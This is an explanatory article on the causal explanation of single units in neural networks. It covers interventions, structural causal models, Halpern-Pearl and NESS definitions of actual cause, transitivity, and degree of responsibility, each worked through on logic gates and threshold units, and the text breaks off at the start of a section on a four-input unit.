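# Causal explanation of single units in neural networks: why a unit activates and what it does to the output

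## What it means to ask why a unit activated

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple nodes. Each node, or unit (often called a "neuron"), takes in several numbers and puts out one. Causal explanation of single units is the attempt to say why a unit put out the number it did on a given input, and how that number affected the network's output. It draws on the philosophy of causation and on experiments in which researchers alter a unit while the network runs.

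### From inputs to an output score

A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds up the products and a further number called the bias. It passes this total through a fixed function, and the result is the unit's activation on that input. A positive incoming number raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The bias is the total when every incoming number is zero. Training sets the weights and biases. Afterward, only the activations vary from input to input.

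McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described an early unit of this kind as an idealised nerve cell that either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory connections, its threshold, are active at about the same time, unless an inhibitory connection is also active. They also assumed that the only delay that matters occurs at the connections, and that the wiring never changes. These assumptions made the cell suitable for logic, and one of the two had long thought of a neuron's response as equivalent to the proposition that its adequate stimulus had occurred. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of 2 gives logical AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. The textbook chapter *The McCulloch-Pitts Neuron (1943)* works through these gates and notes that the original cell had no adjustable weights, because every excitatory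 connection counted as exactly 1, and that Frank Rosenblatt introduced variable weights in 1958. A modern threshold unit has adjustable weights, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise.

Most units in current networks are graded. The standard example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, whose activation is max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. The activation is zero when the sum is negative and equals the sum otherwise. Many large language models use smoother variants. Unlike a threshold unit, which either fires or doesn't, a graded unit can take many values, so one has to ask why its activation was 2 rather than 0, or 2 rather than 1.5. These questions may have different answers.

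Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical work on interpreting networks, give an example small enough to follow by hand. The network takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the larger. It has three ReLU units:

- Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The output is half their sum. For the inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

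Real networks stack many such layers. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. The last layer produces one score, a logit, for each class ("cat", "lorry"), and the class with the highest logit is the network's prediction. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Layers of units alternate with attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and the last layer produces a logit for every token that might come next. Researchers often track the difference between two logits rather than one logit. For example, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares the logits for "is" and "are" after the words "The manager".

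### Upstream and downstream, one occasion and many

"Why did this unit activate?" can mean two things. The upstream question is what in the input and earlier units made the unit activate. The downstream question is what the activation did to the output. For example, when the little network's inputs are 5 and 3, the upstream answer is that Y₁ is 2 because the first input exceeds the second by 2. The downstream answer is that Y₁ adds 1 to the output, which would have been 4 if Y₁ had been zero.

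The two answers cannot simply be joined into one chain, as the same network shows. Lowering the second input from 3 to 2 raises Y₁ from 2 to 3, and Y₁ affects the output. Yet the output is still 5, because Y₃ drops from 8 to 7 and the two changes cancel. Mueller argues that we should expect this by default in neural networks, because many routes connect units in distant layers, and dependence at each step does not guarantee dependence from end to end.

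In practice, most studies take the output as their target, which makes them worse at explaining why a unit activated. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier work had traced how the model continues a numbered list with "4" after "1", "2" and "3", using features, which are patterns of activation across many units that a second, auxiliary network picks out. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the trace showed nothing leading into it. Mueller kept the method and changed only the target, from the logits to the activation of that feature. This revealed earlier features, some of which responded to particular numbers, later ones to runs of numbers, and still later ones to increasing runs. The original analysis had missed them because it kept only what affected the output. This example concerns a feature rather than a single unit, and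 Mueller labelled the features by hand, but a study of units that scores everything by its effect on the logits will miss the same kind of cause.

The question can also be about either one occasion or a general tendency. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of each. "The drought caused the famine" is about a particular drought, and is a claim about token causation, also called singular or actual causation. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is about a kind of driving, and could be true even if a given drowsy driver got home safely. It is a claim about type causation, also called general causation.

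A causal claim about a unit can be general or about one occasion. It is a general claim that Y₁ tends to be active when the first number is larger, and a claim about one occasion that Y₁ was 2 just now because 5 exceeds 3 by 2. Evidence for one kind of claim is weak evidence for the other. Suppose a tester tries the network only on pairs whose first number is larger. Y₂ will be zero every time, so its average effect on the output will be zero. Yet when the network is given 3 and 5, Y₂ contributes 1 of the output's 5. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A unit in an image classifier might usually respond to dogs but have activated on this photograph because of the carpet.

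### A causal model with nothing missing

Structural causal models provide rules for working out what would have happened had Y₁ been zero. Such a model consists of variables and, for each variable it explains, an equation giving its value in terms of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero if not. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks. With the knob on high (3) and the other conditions met, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

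An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. Formally, it replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. It can affect only the variable it sets and those downstream of it. Setting the flame to low (1), perhaps with kerosene and a match, gives rare meat but does not turn the knob or lower the gas level, which stays at 3.

A neural network is already almost in this form, since each unit is a variable and its formula is its structural equation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network with two hidden layers as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). Only the input X comes from outside. The network has no internal randomness, so the same input under the same intervention always yields the same activations. Zeroing a unit means replacing its formula with the constant 0 and recomputing whatever depends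 on it.

A trained network's equations are in its file, and Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate its variables exactly, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. Other sciences lack this advantage. The model of the grill leaves out oxygen and assumes there is enough of it, while an economist has to guess at the equations and can seldom test the guess by experiment.

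The model also shows the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose an input x is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and two threshold units, A and B, each copy x but are not connected to each other. If we only observe the units, B is 1 whenever A is 1, so p(B = 1 | A = 1) = 1. If we instead set A to 1, B still copies x, so it is 1 only half the time. This is written p(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = ½, using the notation the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for setting a variable. A and B are perfectly correlated when observed only because they share an input. If a later unit C receives input only from B, A's activation predicts C's perfectly but contributes nothing to it.

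In a network of three units, one can see that no connection joins A to C. In a large network, A and B may both feed thousands of later units, and one cannot separate their contributions from a recording alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a blunter warning about observation. It reports an analysis of BERT, an older language model, run on 300 sentences from film reviews with random weights in place of trained ones. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple classifier could use the activations to predict this with some success. The correlations are weak evidence, since the analysis deliberately omitted the usual correction for running many tests at once. The classifier's success is more informative, because a random network has learned nothing about praise or blame. The network's activations presumably still carry traces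 of the input words.

### What a complete record leaves open

Knowing a network's equations and all its activations can still leave causal questions unanswered. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with AlphaGo, the deep neural network that beat human champions at the board game Go. Engineers can record all its parameters and every state it passes through on the way to a move, but they can't straightforwardly tell from that record which part of the pattern on the board caused AlphaGo to choose that move. This question is about a single occasion, whereas the paper's example of a general question is whether an opponent's *moyo*, a loose framework for claiming territory, typically causes AlphaGo to invade.

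The record of a network's computation does not settle what caused an output. Geiger and colleagues write that the low-level causal facts about a network are, in an obvious sense, already known, but that vectors and tables of weights do not give people any understanding of what the network is doing. Opacity is only part of the problem, because the question of cause remains even in a perfectly transparent network. The network in the earlier example outputs 5 for the inputs 5 and 3. Was the second input's being 3 a cause of that output? Lowering it to 2 leaves the output at 5, which suggests that it was not. Raising it to 7 changes the output to 7, which suggests that it was. Lowering it to 2 while holding Y₁ at its original value of 2 changes the output to 4.5. Anyone can compute these results from the weights, but the weights do not determine which alternative to compare with the actual case,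 or which units to hold fixed during the comparison.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) point out in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* that a structural causal model does not by itself specify what counts as the cause of an event, so a definition has to be added. They use one due to Joseph Halpern and Pearl and apply it to a network's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses, not to its internal units. In 68.7 per cent of the cases in their experiments, more than one set of features met this definition and contained nothing superfluous, which means there was more than one minimal cause. Their experiments don't show whether the proportion would be similar for internal units, but there is no obvious reason for a definition to yield a single answer there either.

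The weights do determine which variables influence which. *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes influence from causation. For example, how much one waters a plant influences how tall it grows, whatever happened to any particular plant. Knowledge of influence is easy to get in a network. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes, intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture. A unit can nearly always affect the output, but it is harder to tell whether its activation on a particular input was among the causes of the output. This is hardest under overdetermination, where two causes are present and either would be enough on its own, and under preemption, where one cause acts and prevents a backup from acting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that overdetermination is widespread in neural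 networks, and that for many common questions the recorded computation therefore does not single out one explanation.

Ablation is an intervention that replaces a unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated input, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value the unit takes on another, chosen input. For example, a researcher might run the network on "The manager" but give the unit the activation it has on "The managers". A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour.

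There are four kinds of evidence about what single units cause. Philosophers and computer scientists test definitions of cause on examples with a few logic gates, where people have firm opinions about the right answer. In small trained networks, researchers can check every candidate explanation and count how many fit. In large networks, where this isn't possible, they observe when a unit fires and intervene on its activation.

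## Definitions of cause tested on logic gates

A structural causal model gives the result of every intervention, and a definition of cause uses those results to identify what caused a particular event. Philosophers and computer scientists test these definitions on logic gates because the truth tables are short and people mostly agree about which input was responsible. One or a few threshold units can compute each gate, so a definition that gives the wrong answer for a gate will also give it for the same wiring inside a network.

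### The but-for test and Lewis's chains

Under the but-for test, familiar from law, C caused E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. David Hume suggested something like this in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it a logical basis in 1973. For Lewis, E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. He judged such conditionals by the possible worlds closest to the actual one. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) translates this into causal models, where the closest world in which a variable has a different value is the one that results from an intervention setting it to that value. To apply the test to a gate, one flips an input, recomputes the output, and checks whether it has changed.

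| Inputs (A, B) | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Output 1. A and B are each causes | Output 1. No cause | Output 0. A and B are each causes |
| 1, 0 | Output 0. B is the cause | Output 1. A is the cause | Output 1. A and B are each causes |
| 0, 0 | Output 0. No cause | Output 0. A and B are each causes | Output 0. A and B are each causes |

The test works for AND with both inputs on, because turning either input off would turn the output off. When both inputs to OR are on, the output has no cause under the test, which is hard to accept because something turned the gate on. This situation is called overdetermination. AND with both inputs off has the same problem, so an inactive unit can be as hard to explain as an active one. The test always works for XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, because flipping either input always flips the output.

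Preemption defeats the test in another way. Take a circuit with two inputs, A and B, and three gates:

- C = A
- D = B and not A
- E = C or D

With A = B = 1, C is 1, D is 0 and E is 1. A turns E on through C and also keeps D off. If A is switched off, C goes off, but D is no longer suppressed and comes on, so E stays on. Switching off B instead changes neither C nor D, so E again stays on. By the but-for test, neither input caused E, although A plainly did.

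Lewis answered this by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before. In the circuit, C depends on A. E depends on C, because setting C to 0 while A stays at 1 leaves D at 0 and turns E off. So A caused E through C. B starts no such chain, because nothing depends on B while A is on.

The answer fails after a small change to the wiring, in which C rather than A suppresses the backup, so that D = B and not C. This circuit represents a much-discussed example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle otherwise. C stands for Suzy's rock hitting, and D for Billy's. Switching C off now turns D on, so E no longer depends on C and the chain breaks. Halpern and Pearl make the same point with a longer version of the circuit that represents the bottle's state at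 each moment.

Lewis amended his account in 1986 to handle cases like this one, using the notion of a process intrinsic to the cause and its effect. By 2000 he had stopped trying to define that notion formally. That year he also broadened dependence, as Mueller summarises it, to include influence on how or when an event occurs. This broader definition does not help with a binary gate that has no clock, because such a gate can be on in only one way. It might help with a graded unit, where a cause could make the activation 2 rather than 1.5.

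### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the counterfactual test but allowed it to run under altered conditions. They published one version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. The version that researchers now usually apply to neural networks comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the event to explain. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

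- AC1. X really has the values x, and φ really occurs.
- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ does not occur when one sets X to x′ and holds W at its actual values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3. X is minimal. No smaller set drawn from X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The set W can be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

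In the preemption circuit, A is a cause because switching it off, with D held at its actual value of 0, turns off C and therefore E. This is true whether A or C suppresses D, so the definition also works where Lewis's chain broke. B is not a cause, because switching it off while A is on leaves C and E on, whatever is held fixed. AC3 rules out A and B together as a cause, because A passes the test alone.

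The result is different for OR with both inputs on. Switching off A alone leaves the output on, and holding B at its actual value of 1 doesn't change that. The output goes off only if both inputs are switched off, so the pair is the cause and each input is part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to a part of a cause in this sense. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, follow this remark by adopting the 2015 definition but counting every part of a cause as a cause. They then grade the inputs by degree of responsibility. They also object to earlier work in which an input mattered only if changing it alone would change the result, because that excludes both inputs to OR when both are on.

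Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each OR input is a cause by itself, because those versions let W take values it didn't actually have. If B is set to off, the output follows A. This rule alone would also make B a cause in the preemption circuit, since E follows B when A is set to off. Both versions therefore add a condition that the effect must still occur when the candidate has its actual value, even if other variables on the route from candidate to effect are restored to their actual values. B fails this condition because, with A off and B on, restoring D to its actual value of 0 switches E off.

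The 2001 definition allows too many imagined changes. Halpern gives an example in which a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots another gun. As a gate, death = (A and B) or C. In fact A loads, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 definition A's loading is a cause of death, because the death would depend on A if B shot and C didn't. The 2005 version excludes this by requiring the death to still occur when A loads and only some of the imagined changes are made. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives. The 2015 version rules out the imagined case because it permits B only its actual value. Halpern also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both older ones.

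Whether each input to an OR gate counts as a cause or only as part of one is partly a matter of taste. Halpern concedes that calling each input a cause is arguably an advantage of the older definitions, while the 2015 definition has the advantage of treating AND and OR differently. Under the older definitions, if a candidate wins a vote by 17 to 2, the two opposing voters are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if the ballot includes a third candidate for whom nobody votes. Adding an unused option should hardly change what caused the result, and the 2015 definition avoids this problem.

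All these verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. The preemption circuit has the same truth table as an OR gate, with E on whenever A or B is on. Someone who could set A and B and see only E could not tell the two apart. Yet when both inputs are on, A is a cause by itself in the preemption circuit and only part of a cause in the OR gate. Halpern shows that adding variables can change the answer. If the OR gate is replaced with three internal units, one for "only A", one for "only B" and one for "both", any of which can turn the output on, then holding the first two at 0 and switching A off turns the output off. Each input is now a cause by itself, although the truth table is still that of OR. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as a feature, because it shifts the argument to which model is right. For a trained network, the units themselves largely determine that. But the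 causes of an output can still differ between two networks that give the same output for every input, and between descriptions of one network in terms of units and in terms of groups of units.

Inputs of unequal weight raise a further difficulty. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and the fish die if the total reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 120, each company is a but-for cause. If it is 50, the pair is the cause under the 2015 definition. If it is 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under that definition, but under the older versions the smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Whether one input is a cause can therefore depend on values that another input could have taken but didn't. Graded units have a wide range of possible values,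 so the older versions tend to yield more causes when applied to them.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which effect is being explained. Halpern and Pearl discuss a case in which heavy rain in April delayed a forest fire from May to June. Under their definition, the rain is a cause of the fire occurring in June, but not of a fire occurring. Likewise, an input might cause a unit's activation to be 2 rather than 1.5 without causing it to be above zero.

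The hardest objection is that the same gate can call for different answers. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would burn down the forest. This is an OR gate with both inputs on, and most people would blame both arsonists. Now suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so this is also an OR gate with both inputs on, but most people would deny that the antidote caused him to survive. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causality must involve more than the structural equations, and adds a ranking of how normal different situations are. A world with poison and no antidote is less normal than the actual one, so it can't serve as evidence that the antidote was a cause. Units in a trained network come with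 no such ranking, so an experimenter who wants one has to decide what a unit's normal activation is.

Computing time is also a practical obstacle. Checking AC2 means searching for a suitable set of variables to hold fixed, and with 20 other units there are about a million sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. The problem is harder still under the 2001 definition. Strobel and colleagues use bounds on the network's output to rule out many candidates at once, and can find every minimal cause in models of up to 28 input variables within 180 seconds, but a single layer of a language model has thousands of units.

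### Causes as members of sufficient sets

A rival approach starts from what guaranteed the effect, rather than what would have prevented it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that causes are INUS conditions, which *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation* defines as "insufficient but necessary parts of unnecessary but sufficient" conditions. In the two-gun example, suppose that this time A loads, B shoots and C stays at home. Loading the gun is not sufficient for death, but loading and shooting together are, and loading is a necessary part of that combination. The combination is unnecessary because C could have done the killing instead.

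Neither AND nor OR exactly fits the INUS definition, on which a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The pair of inputs that turns an AND gate on is necessary as well as sufficient, and one input is enough to turn on an OR gate. The legal scholar Richard Wright built his NESS test on the idea of membership in a sufficient set, which does apply to both gates. Under this test, a condition was a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held and was enough for the effect, but would not have been enough without it. When both inputs are on, AND has one such set, {A, B}, and OR has two, {A} and {B}, so each input is a cause in both gates. The but-for test identifies no cause for OR with both inputs on or for AND with both off. In the latter case, NESS makes each input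 a cause of the output being 0. For XOR, knowing one input never settles the output, so the only sufficient set contains both.

Preemption is harder for NESS. The preemption circuit has the truth table of OR, so B = 1 is enough for E = 1 whatever A does. B therefore counts as a cause if the test is applied only to the circuit's inputs and output. Applying the test gate by gate avoids this. Since D was off, C was what sufficed for E, and A sufficed for C, so B is not on the path to E. This approach requires causation to be transitive, so that A causes E by causing C. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) treats transitivity as a property of NESS, and rejects one attempt to formalise the test partly because that attempt lacks it.

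The two approaches are closer than they look. Halpern formalised a version of NESS in which a cause is always a single variable's value, and proved it equivalent to the 2005 definition under conditions that hold in all the examples he and Pearl had discussed. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* argues that his version can miss even a but-for cause. Suppose a trainee does not shoot, so the supervisor shoots the victim. The victim would have lived if the supervisor had not fired, yet on Halpern's version the supervisor's shot is not a cause. This is a serious fault because nearly everyone in this literature accepts that such dependence is enough for causation, even if it isn't required.

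### Dependence that does not pass along a chain

Ned Hall's story of the boulder shows the danger of passing causation from gate to gate. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let F stand for the boulder's falling, D for ducking and S for survival:

- D = F
- S = not F or D

When the boulder falls (F = 1), the hiker ducks (D = 1) and survives (S = 1). Ducking depends on the boulder, because the hiker would not have ducked without it. Survival depends on ducking, because setting D to 0 while keeping F at 1 gives S = 0. But survival does not depend on the boulder, because setting F to 0 changes D to 0 and leaves S at 1.

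Lewis's definition makes causation transitive, so it counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. The rule that makes A a cause of E through C in his treatment of preemption also makes the boulder a cause of survival through ducking. Applying NESS gate by gate gives the same result, since F sufficed for D and D sufficed for S. Under the 2015 definition the boulder is not a cause, because turning F off does not turn S off, whichever variables are held fixed.

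That verdict changes if a relay is added to the direct connection, so that N = not F and S = N or D. If N is held at its actual value of 0 and F is switched off, D and S also go off, so the boulder counts as a cause of survival. Halpern discusses the same structure in an example where a switch diverts a train onto one of two tracks that later rejoin. If each track has its own variable, flipping the switch is a cause of the train's arrival. He again appeals to normality, since it is odd to imagine a train that takes neither track. In a network where each layer receives input only from the layer before, the connection from F to S must pass through a relay of this kind, so the definition would count F as a cause there. An experimenter who thinks that answer is wrong has to reject the combination of values used to reach it.

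When does dependence pass along a chain? Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives conditions for the but-for case. Suppose X₁ is a but-for cause of X₂, and X₂ is a but-for cause of X₃. Then X₁ is a but-for cause of X₃ if there are alternative values x₁′, x₂′ and x₃′ such that:

- x₃′ differs from the actual value of X₃;
- setting X₁ to x₁′ gives X₂ the value x₂′;
- setting X₁ to x₁′ and X₂ to x₂′ gives X₃ the value x₃′.

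He also proves the converse, that such values exist whenever X₁ is a but-for cause of X₃. A row of billiard balls meets the conditions, with "not moving" as the alternative value throughout. If the player doesn't shoot, the first ball stays still, and so does the next. The boulder example doesn't meet them, because setting F to 0 gives D = 0, and F = 0 and D = 0 together give S = 1, the value S actually had.

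Even without a bypass, each step in a chain can be causal while the first event does not cause the last. In an example that Halpern takes from Michael McDermott, a dog bites a man's right hand, so he presses the button of a bomb with his left. The bite caused a left-handed press instead of a right-handed one, but the explosion depended on whether he pressed the button at all. Because these contrasts differ, the bite did not cause the explosion. The same mismatch can occur with graded units. One unit might raise another's activation from 1 to 2, while a later unit responds only to whether that activation is above zero.

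Halpern wanted a simpler guarantee that excludes both kinds of failure. As Mueller reports it, dependence carries from X₁ through X₂ to X₃ if X₁ can make X₂ take each of its possible values and every route from X₁ to X₃ runs through X₂. Single units will seldom meet the second condition because, as Mueller pointed out, there are many routes between layers. A bottleneck through which all the information must pass would meet it. The whole vector that one layer passes to the next might be such a bottleneck, but it is much harder to interpret than a unit. Dependence may still carry through when these conditions fail, since they are sufficient but not necessary. If the effect is the exact value of a logit, almost any upstream change will alter it slightly, so Mueller's warning matters most where the effect is a large change or a different answer.

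Ordinary reasoning gives some support to the view that causation is transitive. Hall called transitivity a bedrock datum about causation, but then produced several of the best-known counterexamples. Halpern and Pearl report that he responded by separating two concepts: dependence, which need not pass along a chain, and production, in which one event helps to bring about another, and which does pass along a chain. They doubt that two concepts are needed. Hitchcock (2001) argues instead that the apparent counterexamples have no active route from the supposed cause to its effect. A route is active if the effect depends on the cause along it while everything off the route keeps its actual value. Halpern replies with a circuit in which A switches on both B and C, and either of them is enough to switch on the output. A is a but-for cause of the output, but neither route is active, because when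 the route through B is tested, C stays on and keeps the output on, and the same holds with B and C swapped. An experimenter who tests one route at a time would therefore miss A's effect on the output.

### Neuron diagrams as test cases

Much of this debate uses neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for events, filled circles mark neurons that fired, and arrows show stimulation or inhibition. Hitchcock (2007) recounts in *What's Wrong with Neuron Diagrams?* that Lewis introduced them in 1986 and his students spread them from Princeton to the rest of the field. They became a common way to discuss causation, especially among followers of Lewis's counterfactual theory. Laurie Paul and Ned Hall, two prominent users of the diagrams, have compiled large collections of test cases that others use to check their definitions.

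The argument for using the diagrams is that they specify a structure exactly and leave out the story, so two people who disagree are judging the same structure. Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011), in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, call the diagrams well established and successful for explaining causes. They built a small programming language based on the diagrams. It works out causal relationships and generates alternative scenarios with their outcomes.

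Halpern and Pearl object to how little neuron diagrams can express. A diagram shows the relations among events in one particular context, and it covers only functions of binary inputs that stimulate or inhibit, whereas a structural equation can describe any function. The restriction to binary inputs hardly matters for McCulloch and Pitts's idealised cells, which were binary, but it matters a great deal for a ReLU, whose activation can take any value from zero upward. The polluted river example shows how verdicts can change once intermediate values are possible.

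A second objection is to testing definitions by example at all, and replacing the diagrams with equations would not answer it. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) argues that Halpern and Pearl justified their 2005 revision by the examples it fixed, without arguing that the new clause captures sufficiency, its stated purpose. Albantakis and colleagues add that a definition adjusted to fit familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones, such as networks whose units have more than two states. Halpern partly agrees. He knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

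The arsonist and antidote examples suggest why the dispute has lasted. Both use the same gate, but people judge them differently, so the difference must come from the stories, which a diagram leaves out. For a unit deep inside a trained network, we have the full structure but no story, and nobody has a prior opinion about what caused the unit to activate. We therefore can't test a definition in the usual way, by comparing its results with people's judgements.

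## Exact causes of the firing of a threshold unit

We can work out exactly what each definition of cause implies for a threshold unit, even without opinions to test the definitions against. The arithmetic is simple enough that we can list every set of inputs sufficient to make the unit fire and every way of silencing it.

### Counting the inputs

Suppose every input is either on (1) or off (0) and has a weight of 1. The unit has n inputs, s of them are on, and it fires if at least k are on. If it fires, three results follow:

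- The smallest sufficient set has k members. Any k active inputs guarantee firing, since no other input can lower the total. With only k − 1 of them fixed, the unit would be silent if all the others were off.
- Silencing the unit takes s − k + 1 changes. It goes silent once only k − 1 inputs are on, and s − (k − 1) = s − k + 1.
- Each active input has a degree of responsibility of 1/(s − k + 1).

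The third result uses degree of responsibility, a measure from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* that grades causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes after which the effect would depend on that cause. A non-cause has degree 0. Here, switching off s − k of the other active inputs leaves exactly k on, all of them critical, so N = s − k.

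Chockler and Halpern illustrate the measure with elections, which work like threshold units. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must change their votes before any one vote is critical, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. At 1001–0, each supporter has responsibility 1/501.

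Suppose a unit has four inputs, A to D, and fires if at least three are on. With inputs 1110, the only smallest sufficient set is {A, B, C}. Switching off any of the three stops the unit firing, so each has responsibility 1, while D has 0. With inputs 1111, there are four smallest sufficient sets, each leaving out one input. Two inputs must now be switched off to stop the unit firing, so each input has responsibility ½. Turning D on therefore halves the responsibility of A, B and C, although their values and their connections to the unit are unchanged.

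The same formulas apply to larger units. If 600 inputs are on and the threshold is 500, the smallest sufficient sets have 500 members, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Silencing the unit requires switching off 101 active inputs, so each has a responsibility of 1/101. An experimenter who switched off one input at a time would find that none of the 600 affected whether the unit fired. Chockler and Halpern suggest interpreting responsibility as a measure of fault tolerance. Under this interpretation, 1/101 means that the unit would keep firing after losing any 100 of its active inputs.

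Responsibilities need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the effect. They total 3 for inputs 1110, 2 for 1111 and about 5.9 for the large unit. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) objects that the measure ignores how many different contingencies would make a cause critical. For example, A has responsibility ½ in an OR gate with two inputs on, where it becomes critical only if B goes off. It has the same responsibility in the four-input unit with all inputs on, where it becomes critical if any one of B, C or D goes off.

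Responsibility was first defined using the 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) notes that a cause under that definition is always the value of a single variable. Under the 2015 definition, one can instead count the members of the smallest cause that contains the input. This gives the same answer for these units, because each such cause has s − k + 1 members. Responsibility is hard to compute in an arbitrary causal model, but when the weights are equal it takes only a subtraction.

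### Averaging over the other inputs

Albantakis and colleagues published a different approach in the journal *Entropy* in 2019. Its principles come from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, but the calculation does not involve consciousness. It covers one step at a time, from a set of inputs to the units they feed directly, and has four parts.

1. Average over everything else. To find what A = 1 does by itself, one sets A to 1, runs through every combination of the other inputs with equal weight, and records how often the unit fires.
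2. Compare this with the case where A is also left open. The effect ratio is log₂ of the chance of firing with A on, divided by the chance with all inputs left open. A ratio of 1 bit means that A doubled the chance. The cause ratio goes the other way: it is log₂ of the chance that A was on given that the unit fired, divided by the chance that A was on anyway. For a single unit, the two ratios are equal by Bayes' rule.
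3. Test whether a set does more than its parts. One cuts the set into parts in every permitted way, and finds the cut that lowers the ratio least. The amount lost under that cut is the set's irreducible strength. A single unit's firing can't be divided, so when one looks for its cause, the strength of a candidate is just the cause ratio.
4. Allow one cause per event. The candidate with the greatest strength is the actual cause. If it ties with a larger set that contains it, the smaller set wins. If the tie is between sets that don't contain one another, the cause is undetermined between them.

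The table applies this to three gates with both inputs on. XNOR outputs 1 when its inputs match.

| Gate | Chance of output 1 | With A on | With A and B on | Actual cause | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | ¾ | 1 | 1 | A or B, undetermined | 0.415 bits |
| AND | ¼ | ½ | 1 | A and B together | 2 bits |
| XNOR | ½ | ½ | 1 | A and B together | 1 bit |

For OR, turning on either A or B raises the chance of output 1 from ¾ to 1, which gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The pair does no better, so the cause is a single input rather than the pair. For AND, each input alone doubles the chance and the pair quadruples it, so the pair is the cause, at 2 bits. For XNOR, turning A on leaves the chance at ½, so its effect ratio is log₂ 1 = 0. The same is true of B, so neither input has any effect by itself.

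The account lists effects separately from causes. In the AND gate, A and B each have an effect of 1 bit, and the pair has a further effect of 1 bit beyond what either does alone. In the OR gate, both inputs have an effect, although only one can be the cause.

An active input can also make the output less likely. Albantakis and colleagues give a version of the antidote story in which the assassin does poison the king's tea and a bodyguard adds an antidote. The king dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so he survives in three of the four combinations. Given the poison, his chance of survival falls from ¾ to ½, so the log ratio is negative. Some accounts would call the poison a preventative cause, but under this one it plays no causal role in his survival, and the antidote is the cause at 0.415 bits.

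### The four-input unit and the theorem

The unit that needs at least three of its four inputs on fires for five of the 16 input patterns: the one with all inputs on and the four with one input off.

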